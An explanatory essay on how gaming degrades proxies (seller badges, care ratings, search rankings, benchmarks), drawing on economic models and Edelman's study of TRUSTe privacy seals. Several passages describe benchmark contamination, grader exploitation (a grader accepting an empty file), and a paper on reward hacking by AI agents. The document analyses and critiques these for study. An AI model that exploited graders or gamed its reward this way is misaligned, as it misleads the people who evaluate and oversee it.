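# How gaming makes certificates, quality scores, search rankings and benchmarks less informative

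## What a quality proxy is and how it loses information

A quality proxy is an observable sign that people or machines use in place of a quality they cannot easily observe. A shopper on an online marketplace cannot see whether a seller is honest and will send the right goods, so she looks for a "trusted seller" badge. A family choosing a nursing home cannot watch how the staff care for residents at night, so they compare star ratings that a government agency computes from inspections and staffing records. Someone with a medical question has no time to check every page for reliability, so he opens the ones that a search engine ranks first.

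Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives more examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. People use these proxies because they have to make decisions and what they care about is often too complicated to measure. This reason is even stronger for an automated evaluator, a machine procedure that reads signs and returns a score, a rank or a choice. A program can check in a fraction of a second whether a page carries a seal, but it cannot inspect the warehouse. It may also have to apply one rule to millions of candidates, which favours signs with a fixed format.

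Some proxies count only some of the features that make up the quality. Neth calls these "subset proxies", and a care rating that includes staffing hours but omits kindness would be one. Other proxies track something that nobody values for its own sake but that tends to accompany the quality. Most badges are of this kind, and they depend on a correlation that may not last.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

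The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets, and each country tended to pick the measure of the money stock that had been most steadily related to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might have explained some decline, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

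Goodhart turned this into a law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The bank printed the paper in 1976. Goodhart says he meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and never expected anyone to use it seriously.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, made a similar statement in the same decade. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote the statement in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and remark that it arguably came first.

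Campbell claims that the indicator gets worse as a measure and that the activity behind it gets worse too. A small example of Neth's shows how the second can happen. Suppose only x and y matter, both are worth the same, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Somebody who starts at x = y = 3 has a total value of 6. If the proxy counts only x, she raises x to about 4.25 and lets y drop to zero, so the proxy goes up while the total falls to about 4.25. If she had started at x = y = 2, with a total of 4, doing the same would have left her slightly better off. So chasing a proxy does not always do harm, and whether it does is a separate question from whether the proxy still measures anything.

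The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on auditing in British universities. *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, by Hood and Piotrowska, points out that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In her next sentence, which is more exact but gets less attention, Strathern argued that as examination performance becomes an expectation, it becomes a poorer way to tell one student from another.

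Taken literally, all of these wordings claim too much. The blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reproduces an objection by the economics writer Noah Smith. Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease, and the correlation still holds when governments promote handwashing through rules for food workers and lessons in schools. This is presumably because washing removes germs whatever the washer's motive. A target can therefore keep all, some or none of its value as a measure, and it helps to be able to tell how much it has lost.

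### How much a badge tells a buyer

A proxy is informative to the extent that knowing it improves a prediction of the quality it stands for. For a proxy that a candidate either has or lacks, the simplest measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of good candidates that have it divided by the share of bad candidates that have it.

Take a marketplace with 1,000 sellers, of whom 800 are good and 200 bad, where 60% of the good sellers and 10% of the bad ones hold a badge. That makes 480 good holders and 20 bad ones, so a buyer who picks a holder at random gets a good seller 96% of the time. Odds give the same answer. Before the buyer sees the badge, the odds that a seller is good are 4 to 1. The badge multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is 60/10, or 6, to give 24 to 1.

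Now let more of the bad sellers obtain the badge while everything else stays the same.

| Bad sellers with the badge | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a holder is good | Chance that a seller without it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 96% | 64% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 83% | 76% |
| 60% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.67 | 73% | 94% |

A buyer who ignores badges and picks at random has an 80% chance of getting a good seller. Choosing a seller with the badge used to raise that chance by 16 percentage points, but now raises it by fewer than three, to about 83%. At a likelihood ratio of 1, the badge adds nothing, since good and bad sellers hold it equally often. Below 1, a seller with the badge is less likely to be good than one picked at random, so a buyer does better by avoiding the badge.

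Another advantage of the likelihood ratio is that it does not depend on the share of sellers who are good, although the buyer's chance of getting a good seller does. If only 20% of sellers are good, a badge with the original ratio of 6 raises the odds that a seller is good from 1:4 to 6:4, a 60% chance. The badge is as informative as before, but the buyer should be much more careful because fewer sellers are good.

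### When scores rise but the order holds

Score inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in quality. It often accompanies a loss of information, and people easily confuse the two. If every restaurant in a city gains half a star without cooking any better, the ratings are inflated but still rank the restaurants in the same order. A diner who knows about the shift loses nothing, but one who follows a fixed rule, such as "nothing under four stars", will choose some worse restaurants until she raises her cut-off.

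The badge example also shows that counting badges, or watching an average score climb, is a poor way to find out whether a proxy still works. Suppose the issuer relaxes its standards so that 90% of good sellers and 15% of bad ones hold the badge. The number of badges rises from 500 to 750, although no seller has improved. The badge is still as informative as before, because 720 of the 750 holders are good, which is again 96%, and the likelihood ratio is still 6. In the earlier case, where half of the bad sellers got the badge, the number of badges rose only from 500 to 580, but nearly all of the information was lost.

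Scores lose information when they rise unevenly. If a weak candidate gains 30 points and a strong one gains five, their order may flip. A ceiling can also remove information, even when everyone gains the same amount. On a scale that stops at 100, adding ten points to scores of 92, 96 and 99 turns them all into 100, so the scores no longer distinguish the candidates.

Hood and Piotrowska describe a related problem in British public spending figures. Once officials benefit from reporting a higher figure, any change in the reported number combines a real change with a change in how they report. An outsider who sees only the number cannot separate the two, and has to check the number against something the officials do not control.

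### Five routes to degradation

Gaming is effort that raises the proxy without raising the quality. Hood and Piotrowska recall a cartoon from the Soviet magazine *Krokodil* in which a nail factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one enormous nail. The nail is real and no rule forbids it. They use "gaming" only for conduct like this, which stops short of fabrication. Both mislead a buyer who relies on the proxy, so the word covers fabrication here too. How much information gaming destroys depends on who can do it easily. If every candidate has the same gaming ability, the result may be little more than inflation. If that ability varies, the proxy begins to reflect it as well as quality, and formal models of gaming depend on this difference. Goodhart notes that authorities like to show that they have met their targets, and may hold back when they notice those they regulate manipulating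 the outcome.

A sign can also become less informative while every holder follows the rules, through adverse selection, the tendency of worse candidates to seek a sign more eagerly than better ones. In the badge example, suppose the issuer's check passes 60% of the good sellers who apply and 10% of the bad ones. If everybody applies, the likelihood ratio is 6. But well-known sellers may see no need for a badge. If only one in five good sellers applies, while every bad one does, then 12% of good sellers and 10% of bad sellers end up with it. The ratio falls to 1.2, the same as if everybody had applied and the check had passed half of the bad sellers, even though the check is just as strict as before. Benjamin Edelman looked for this pattern in website certificates.

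With selective reporting, a candidate tries several times and publishes only the best result. The published result is genuine, but the reader doesn't know how many attempts it took. Suppose a good candidate passes some test 60% of the time and a bad one passes 10% of the time, by luck. With one attempt each, the good candidate is 6 times as likely to pass. If the bad candidate can make five independent attempts in private and show only a pass, its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If good candidates do the same, their chance rises to about 99%, but that is only about 2.4 times the bad candidate's chance, so a pass is still less informative than it was with one attempt each.

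Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers. The model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Contamination can happen unintentionally, because developers gather training text in bulk from the web, which includes published tests. It distorts rankings when it is uneven, because models trained on more of the test move up relative to models trained on less.

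The last route is grader exploitation. The grader is the program that marks the answers in a benchmark, and a candidate exploits it by obtaining marks through a fault in the program instead of by doing the task. If a grader accepts an empty file as a correct answer, full marks show only that the candidate submitted an empty file. Grader exploitation is a form of gaming when the candidate does it on purpose, but it deserves its own name because the evaluator can fix it by repairing the program, without changing the questions.

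### Which failures need an opponent

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the same failures by mechanism. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial variant requires a strategic actor, someone with their own goals who responds to the measure.

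Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. If a score equals quality plus random error, picking the top scorers partly means picking lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly mild, because a higher score still suggests a better candidate, though the winner is less good than the score suggested.

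Extremal Goodhart arises when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so readings near the top of the scale no longer match the damage. Causal Goodhart arises when the evaluator's intervention changes the relationship. For example, building many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind enough to invalidate the model.

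Adversarial Goodhart includes the "cobra effect", named after a story (Manheim and Garrabrant say "supposed") in which the authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Gaming and deliberate grader exploitation also belong here. So does selective reporting when a candidate uses it on purpose, though it works by making the regressional effect worse, because the candidate draws repeatedly from the noise and keeps the luckiest draw. Adverse selection fits less neatly, since the bad sellers act in their own interest but do nothing to the measure except apply for it. Accidental contamination requires no opponent. It resembles a case that Manheim and Garrabrant describe as an ignored additional cause, where a score depends on both the goal and another factor that the evaluator has left out. For a contaminated test, that factor is how much of the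 test the model has already seen.

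## Why gaming destroys information and when it does not

### Signs that better candidates find cheaper

A sign can stay informative even when everybody works hard to get it. Suppose a marketplace badge brings any seller an extra $100 of profit, and the issuer gives it to sellers who pass a set number of surprise inspections. An honest seller keeps her stock in order anyway, so each inspection costs her only $10 in lost time. A dishonest seller has to hide things first, which costs him $25. If the issuer requires three inspections, both get the badge, because even he spends only $75 to gain $100. If it requires five, the badge would cost him $125, so he doesn't try for it, while she spends $50 and still profits. Only the honest seller then has the badge, though the inspections haven't made anyone more honest.

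This is the logic of signalling theory, which goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). It requires that each further increase in the sign be easier for better candidates. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, note that when this holds, and the evaluator wants to favour better candidates, there is an equilibrium in which every candidate's sign reveals her quality exactly, so the evaluator could not become more accurate by using the sign differently.

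The condition fails when the cost depends on something besides quality. If the dishonest seller has a cousin in the inspectorate who warns him the day before, an inspection might cost him only $5. Requiring five inspections would then no longer keep him out. Requiring twelve would drive away the honest seller, who would have to spend $120, while the dishonest one would still apply because he would spend only $60.

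### A model with two hidden traits

Frankel and Kartik build this second trait into their model, using a framework that they credit to Prendergast and Topel (1996). Each candidate has a quality, η, and a gaming ability, γ, and the evaluator can see neither. She sees only a sign, x:

x = η + mβγ

Here m is how easily the sign can be manipulated, and β is how strongly the evaluator's decision depends on it. If the evaluator is a search engine, η is a website's true relevance, x is what the engine can read from the site's pages, and γ is the owner's skill at search engine optimisation or willingness to do it.

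The term mβγ is the amount by which the candidate chooses to inflate the sign. Suppose that inflating it by b costs b²/(2mγ), so that each further unit costs more than the last. Each unit raises the decision by β. The candidate inflates the sign until the marginal cost, b/(mγ), equals β, which gives b = mβγ. Candidates therefore game more when the sign is easier to manipulate, when they are better at gaming, and when more depends on the sign.

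Suppose m = 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1. (Setting the averages to zero doesn't affect the error, because an average amount of gaming raises every sign equally and the evaluator can subtract it.) The evaluator gives each candidate a score of βx and wants it to be close to η. Her mean squared error is the average squared gap between the score and η. If she ignores the sign and gives everyone the average score, her error is 1.

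She starts with data from a time when nobody had a reason to game. In those data x equals η, so she naively sets β = 1. The candidates respond, and x becomes η + γ. Her score for each candidate is now wrong by γ, and the mean squared error is 1, which is no better than if she had ignored x.

Suppose she notices, collects new data and re-estimates. Half of the variation in x now comes from gaming, so the best weight on x is 0.5. But candidates game less when the weight is 0.5, so the next round of data supports a higher weight. In general, if she has been using β, the new estimate is 1/(1 + β²). Her weights run 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, converging to about 0.68. This is a fixed point, because candidates who respond to a weight of 0.68 produce data in which 0.68 is the best weight.

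The error for any weight β is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is real quality that the evaluator fails to reward, and the second is gaming that she rewards by mistake. At the fixed point the error is 0.318, much better than 1, but she can reduce it to 0.289 if she commits to a weight of about 0.59.

### Why relying less on the sign helps

Splitting the error another way shows where the gain comes from. One part remains even if the evaluator reads the sign as well as possible, because x mixes quality with gaming. The other part arises when she gives the sign a weight that doesn't suit the data she has.

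| Weight on the sign (β) | Error from mixed data | Error from an unsuitable weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sign ignored) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the top row, the sign has no consequences, so nobody games it and it is perfectly informative, but the evaluator gets nothing from it. At the fixed point of 0.68, she uses the data as well as she can, so a small step away barely increases her error. A small step down also makes candidates game less, which improves the data straight away. Going down to 0.59 removes 0.06 of the first kind of error and adds only 0.03 of the second.

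The rule is hard to keep to because each re-estimate looks like an improvement. An evaluator who has committed to 0.59 can run a regression on her data and find that the best weight is 0.74. If she switches and the candidates don't react, her error falls to 0.258. But they will react, and her error will then rise to 0.370, which is worse than at the fixed point. In the sequence above, the fourth weight, 0.61, was almost ideal, with an error of 0.291, but the next re-estimate, though done correctly, moved her away from it.

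Competition makes it even harder for evaluators to underuse data deliberately. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that does this with credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals, as is a college that does it with admission tests. In a market with many evaluators, each will tend to use the data as they stand, and all of them end up at the fixed point. A large search engine or marketplace has a better chance of keeping a lower weight, because candidates adapt specifically to its rule.

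### What decides how much information goes

The information loss in this model comes entirely from differences in gaming ability. If everyone had a γ of 1, the naive evaluator would see x = η + 1 for every candidate. She could subtract 1 and recover each candidate's quality exactly.

Frankel and Kartik combine the main influences in one ratio, mσ_γ/σ_η, where σ_γ is the spread of gaming ability and σ_η is the spread of quality. The more candidates differ in gaming ability compared with quality, the more information is lost under a given rule. A sign is therefore more vulnerable to gaming when candidates are nearly equal in quality, because small differences in gaming can decide their order.

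Gaming also destroys less information when better candidates tend to be better at gaming. With a weight of 1 and the numbers used above, x accounts for half of the variation in quality if quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, 75% if their correlation is 0.5, and 25% if it is −0.5. Frankel and Kartik think the correlation is likely to be positive for school tests, since money helps with both real preparation and test coaching. They think it could plausibly be negative for fake reviews, because a seller who buys reviews may also skimp on the product. By this reasoning, the same amount of gaming should remove more information from product ratings than from exam results.

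Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that once scores reach a ceiling, gaming destroys information even when everyone is equally able to game. Their analysis covers only rules in which the score rises linearly with the sign, so it does not show what happens with pass marks.

### Gaming that the evaluator can undo

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) covers a case where gaming can be corrected for. A statistician has clean data on past candidates and publishes a formula for future ones. She knows the cost of manipulation, which is the same for everyone. Suppose the formula awards two points for each unit of some reported figure, and inflating the figure by an amount a costs a candidate 2a². Everyone then inflates by 0.5, which adds one point to each score. The statistician subtracts one point from the formula's starting value and predicts as well as before.

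If the cost of inflating a figure depends on the percentage added, candidates with higher true figures inflate by more, so the evaluator has to award fewer points per unit. With comparable costs, about 1.46 points per unit of the inflated figure have the same effect as 2 points per unit of the true one.

The candidates are still worse off. In the first example, each spends 0.5 on inflation that gains nothing because the formula already allows for it. Stopping would leave a candidate even worse off, since an honest candidate would save 0.5 but score a full point too low. Hennessy and Goodhart call this an inefficient equilibrium. Their correction keeps the sign informative only because candidates have no hidden differences in gaming ability, and they say that such differences stop Frankel and Kartik's evaluator from removing the error.

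A related credit-scoring model shows that giving a manipulable figure less weight is not always the lender's best response. In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennesy let each borrower choose only whether to inflate a figure by a fixed amount, at a private cost that varies from person to person. When the figure is a weak predictor of repayment, the lender does best by giving it less weight, so that few borrowers inflate it. When it is a strong predictor, the lender may do better by giving it so much more weight that everyone inflates it, and then subtracting the fixed amount from every borrower's figure.

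This is consistent with the earlier result, because gaming destroys information when some candidates game and others don't. Suppose a share p of borrowers fakes, regardless of their true figures. The noise this adds is proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero when nobody or everybody fakes and largest when half of them do.

### When the effort is worth something

In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming produces nothing of value. They contrast this with Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), where effort in response to a rule can also produce something the evaluator wants. A student who studies for a test may learn the subject, and a care home may hire more nurses to improve its rating. An evaluator who wants to encourage this kind of effort has a reason to put more weight on the sign, even if this reduces accuracy.

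Gaming ability may also be worth knowing about. A college might care whether applicants can prepare well for an exam, since they will have to do it again. Frankel and Kartik study an evaluator who wants to predict a mixture of η and γ. With m = 1 and no correlation, she should still rely on the sign less than at the fixed point if γ makes up less than about 38% of the mixture, and more if it makes up a larger share. So before an evaluator lowers the weight on a sign, she needs to decide whether the trait that helps people raise it is part of what she is looking for.

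### Pass marks and noisy tests

Many evaluators have to make a yes-or-no decision. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, including in a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. The evaluator chooses and announces a rule, anticipating that candidates will spend money or effort changing their features to get a yes.

Suppose that candidates deserve to pass if their true mark is at least 70, that a pass is worth $10 to each of them, and that faking costs $1 a mark. If the pass mark is 70, candidates between 60 and 70 will fake the difference. If the evaluator raises it to 80, only candidates with true marks above 70 will fake their way up, so the right people pass, though many of them cheat. But if some candidates can fake at 50 cents a mark, they will reach 80 from anywhere above 60. Raising the pass mark to 90 would stop the undeserving ones, but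 it would also shut out some deserving candidates who pay $1 a mark. According to Hennessy and Goodhart, Hardt and his co-authors consider only costs that depend in a particular way on where a candidate starts and ends up. Such costs don't allow for a separate gaming ability, which is why moving the threshold can be so effective.

Even when faking costs everyone the same, it may be impossible to offset it by raising the pass mark. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study a regulator who wants to approve cars that meet an emission standard, while manufacturers can fit devices that falsify the test. In their example, a car's true score is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 2, and the car complies if its score is at least 0. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer. Faking a score that is d points higher costs d/(1 + d), multiplied by a number that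 sets the overall cost of faking.

If that number is 2, the regulator can set the pass mark at 1. The maker of a car at 0 would have to spend the full value of approval to raise its score to 1, so no maker of a car below 0 tries, and the regulator makes no mistakes. If she had set the pass mark at 0, every car above −1 would have passed, and a third of the approved cars would have fallen short of the standard.

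If the number is 1.3, even the highest score can be worth faking. The manufacturer of a car just below 0 can fake a 2 for about 0.87 and gain 1. The regulator does best to approve such a car with a probability of about 13% when it shows its true score. The manufacturer then gains nothing by faking, and the regulator wrongly approves about 13% of these cars instead of all of them. The probability falls for dirtier cars and reaches zero at about −1.33. Manufacturers of complying cars still fake the top score, and their cars are always approved. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that an optimal test has to allow it.

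When faking costs 1, the regulator must also reject some complying cars. She approves them only 80% of the time, because a higher chance of approval would make faking worthwhile for very dirty cars. If faking costs nothing, the test gives no information about the car, and she decides as she would without it.

Equal gaming ability does not guarantee that information survives. Everyone in this model faces the same known cost of faking, and information still disappears once that cost is low enough. In Frankel and Kartik's model, better candidates still send higher signals when gaming ability is equal, but a pass mark lets a bad candidate send exactly the same signal as a good one. Detection can help, because a regulator who sees how much faking has taken place can trust a good grade less in proportion. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that this is most valuable when the cost of faking is low.

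### A spike before the crash

The evaluator in these models decides once. An investor who watches a startup's monthly figures has a different problem, because the startup can choose when to fake them. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor who wants to keep funding a viable company and drop an unviable one. A viable company's figures grow at a steady average rate, with random ups and downs. An unviable company's figures stay flat on average, unless the company pays to boost them. As the figures come in, the investor updates her estimate of how likely the company is to be viable, and she stops funding it once that estimate falls below a cut-off.

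An unviable company that cares enough about the future boosts most when its reputation is at the investor's cut-off. It doesn't boost when its reputation is very good, because it is in little danger, or very bad, because boosting would no longer help much. Average performance can therefore rise while the investor's confidence falls. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the company is unviable, and unviable companies are not yet boosting, she should expect growth at 70% of the viable rate. If that chance rises to 60% and unviable companies now boost four-fifths of the time, she should expect 88%. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Luckin Coffee, Theranos and WeWork reported impressive growth not long before investors withdrew. Three famous cases are weak evidence, since nobody has counted the companies that reported strong growth and went on to do well.

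They also find that the investor can learn less from a more precise measure. With very noisy figures, she learns nothing. With very precise figures, she would immediately spot an unviable company that didn't boost, so such a company boosts nearly all the time. If she can act quickly, she again learns nothing useful. She does best with moderately precise figures. Delays in her decisions can also help, because they make boosting less urgent.

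### Effort that moves to whatever the evaluator measures

Candidates can also raise a sign honestly, by moving effort to what it measures, as in Neth's example with x and y. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard economic analysis, in which workers who are paid for the measurable parts of a job neglect the parts that are hard to measure. The sign still reports the measured quality accurately, since that quality has improved, but it becomes a worse guide to overall quality because a high score may now go with neglect elsewhere.

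Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Reward hacking is their term for getting a high measured score without doing what the designer wanted. They claim that it is unavoidable under any finite evaluation and gets worse without limit as agents gain tools.

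In their model, a task has N kinds of quality, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the agent has limited effort. The agent weights each quality by a mix of the designer's weight and the evaluation's weight, which is zero for any quality the evaluation leaves out. For example, suppose two qualities matter equally to the designer but only one is measured, and the mix is half and half. The agent then gives the measured quality a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one a weight of 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, while the designer would want 50%. The total value is about 5% lower than it would be with an even split.

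The number of things to check grows faster than the number of tools, because pairs of tools can also go wrong. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If one pair in five can go wrong in its own way, an evaluator must check 19 things for ten tools (the 10 tools and 9 pairs) and 1,090 for a hundred. An evaluator who has time for only one check per tool covers 53% of these with ten tools and 9% with a hundred.

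Wang and Huang's axioms, which they say no alignment researcher should find deniable, don't by themselves imply that an agent's effort will be distorted. Suppose the evaluation is a single overall score that weighs every quality as the designer does. This score is incomplete under the axioms, because it has one dimension and the task has many, but an agent that maximises it does exactly what the designer wants. The distortion comes from a further assumption, that the evaluation gives no credit for some qualities. Wang and Huang reply that a single score controls only one direction of improvement, but in their model the designer's goal is a single weighted sum, so one direction is enough if it is the right one. Whether real evaluators can find that direction is an empirical question. They also allow that effort on a measured quality may improve an unmeasured one, which weakens the distortion.

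The claim that things get worse without limit has a bigger gap, because it requires the distortion to grow as coverage shrinks and the proof relies on an earlier result that shows only that some distortion exists. In the square-root example, extended to many equally important qualities, the loss is 5% of the attainable value when the evaluation covers half of them, 3.5% when it covers a tenth and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. With no coverage the loss is zero, because the agent then follows only the designer's aims. The claim can hold if the reward grows more concentrated as coverage shrinks. If the same total reward falls on one quality in a hundred, the loss is about 80%. The loss therefore depends on how heavily the evaluation rewards the few qualities it measures, and the number it misses is a poor guide by itself.

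Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose a useful one, in which a researcher gives the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measures how well it does on qualities that its evaluation leaves out.

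## Privacy seals on websites

In the late 1990s more and more websites asked visitors for names, addresses and card numbers, but visitors could not see what happened to this information. A privacy seal was a logo that a site could display once an outside organisation had accepted its privacy practices. The first came from TRUSTe, a non-profit that an industry consortium and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, launched in June 1997. BBBOnLine, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, introduced its own seal in March 1999.

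Regulators as well as shoppers relied on the seals. Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999), in *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, a report to Congress by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described them as an easy way for consumers to find sites that followed good privacy principles. The FTC concluded that a law on online privacy was not yet appropriate, though it changed its mind within a year.

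### How a site got a seal

The TRUSTe and BBBOnLine seal programmes both required a site to tell visitors what it collected and why, offer them some choice about it, let them see their own data, and keep the data secure. TRUSTe reviewed each site's privacy statement. It also planted traceable entries in customer databases to see whether sites honoured requests to be removed, and it could call in an auditor if it suspected a violation. BBBOnLine required applicants to fill in a compliance questionnaire, join a scheme for settling disputes with customers, belong to the Better Business Bureau, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

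Websites paid certifiers for their privacy seals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Web Privacy Programs Are Scrutinized* (2000), a TRUSTe seal cost between $299 and $6,999, depending on the size of the company, and a BBBOnLine seal cost between $200 and $6,000. A certifier paid this way loses a fee whenever it rejects a site.

BBBOnLine seems to have been harder to satisfy. In late 2000 it had about 1,400 applicants that did not yet meet its standards, including Microsoft and AOL, two of its own corporate sponsors. AOL already had a TRUSTe seal. A third programme, WebTrust, sent accountants to inspect each site every 90 days. This reportedly cost some sites a six-figure sum, and only two sites had WebTrust's privacy seal. None of the three programmes had ever revoked a seal.

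TRUSTe's reluctance to punish its members drew the most criticism. *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008) lists a dozen incidents. GeoCities, a web-hosting company, kept its seal after the FTC charged it with misleading users about their personal data. When RealNetworks' music software was found to be secretly recording what people listened to, TRUSTe declined to investigate because the software was not a website. TRUSTe defended itself by saying its goal was to fix problems and change business practices, not to expel sites.

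### Edelman's comparison

Incidents like these show that some bad sites had seals, but a buyer needs to know whether sites with seals were better on the whole. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without seals among roughly half a million of the most popular sites, using a list from a large American internet provider.

Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address into every form it found and counted the messages that arrived at each address. It installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. It also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups, attempts to exploit weaknesses in the visitor's browser, and links to other bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor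 rated it unfavourably.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most sites with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, but sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Trustworthy sites were about 0.45 times as likely to have the seal as untrustworthy ones (the likelihood ratio), so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have treated the seal as a mild warning.

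Popularity might have explained the gap, so Edelman ran probit regressions, which estimate how each factor changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. With no other factors included, the coefficient on the TRUSTe seal was −0.356, which reproduces the gap in the table. It shrank to −0.302 when he controlled for traffic and to −0.276 when he also controlled for whether the address ended in .com or .org. Both estimates remained highly significant. The last one corresponds to a failure rate of about 4.6% for a site with the seal, compared with 2.5% for a similar site without it.

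Site complexity is a more serious concern, because TRUSTe's members tended to be complex sites, and a site with sign-up forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than one that only displays text. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that had web forms or offered software. The coefficient shrank to −0.187 but remained significant at the 5% level. For a very popular site, it implies a failure rate of roughly 7% with the seal and a little under 5% without it. Complexity therefore explains a good part of the raw gap, and "more than twice as likely" overstates the difference between otherwise similar sites.

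The evidence for BBBOnLine is weaker than the percentages suggest, because only three of its sites failed. At the average rate, about seven would have failed, and three or fewer would fail by chance about 7% of the time. The regressions on the full sample favour the BBBOnLine seal, but none of the coefficients is significant at the 5% level. Among complex sites the printed coefficient is negative, though this may be a misprint, since Edelman writes that the good result holds there too. The data show no sign that BBBOnLine had TRUSTe's problem. Industry sources attribute this to BBBOnLine's more detailed checks on applicants.

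### Did the members get worse?

Edelman also predicted that TRUSTe's membership would deteriorate. A new certifier needs reputable members to make its seal respected, but once the seal is respected, less reputable sites have a reason to want it. To test this prediction, he got old membership lists from the Internet Archive and checked how many sites on each list SiteAdvisor now rated untrustworthy.

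| Date | TRUSTe members | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.6% |
| April 2004 | 1,225 | 2.3% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

The absence of untrustworthy sites at the start means little, since a list of 28 sites would quite often include none by chance. The later rise is more convincing because the number of untrustworthy sites went from 26 in 2000 to 53 in 2006, on lists of about the same length.

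These figures rest on the assumption that a site that behaved badly in 2006 had always done so. Dishonest members that shut down before SiteAdvisor could test them may also make the early lists look cleaner than they were. But each site has only one rating, so the trend cannot come from individual sites getting worse. It has to come from changes in which sites were on the list, as adverse selection would produce.

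The main comparison covers only one point in time, so it cannot show when the 50 bad sites became bad. Some may have been bad when they applied, and others may have behaved well until they had the seal. This makes no difference to a visitor, but it matters to the certifier, because stricter entry checks would keep out the first group, while only repeated checks would catch the second.

### TRUSTe's reply

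Edelman announced an early version of the results in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, and TRUSTe (2006) published a reply that September. TRUSTe wrote that its certification process was rigorous because, on average, 12% of applicants failed and every site that passed had to change its policies, practices or website first.

A 12% failure rate is compatible with everything Edelman found. If the 924 TRUSTe sites in his sample were what remained of 1,050 applicants, TRUSTe would have turned down 126. Even if all 126 were untrustworthy, another 50 untrustworthy sites still received seals, or 5.4% of the sites with seals. About 17% of applicants would then have been untrustworthy, nearly seven times the rate among other sites, so adverse selection would have been much worse than the final figures suggest. The required changes don't show that a site became trustworthy either, since it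 can rewrite its privacy policy and keep sending spam.

TRUSTe also argued that SiteAdvisor tended to err on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. But if SiteAdvisor had wrongly failed 1% of sites both with and without a seal, correcting the error would leave failure rates of about 4.4% against 1.5%, a larger ratio than before. The objection holds only if SiteAdvisor was especially harsh on the kind of site that joined TRUSTe, which the regression on complex sites suggests was true to some extent.

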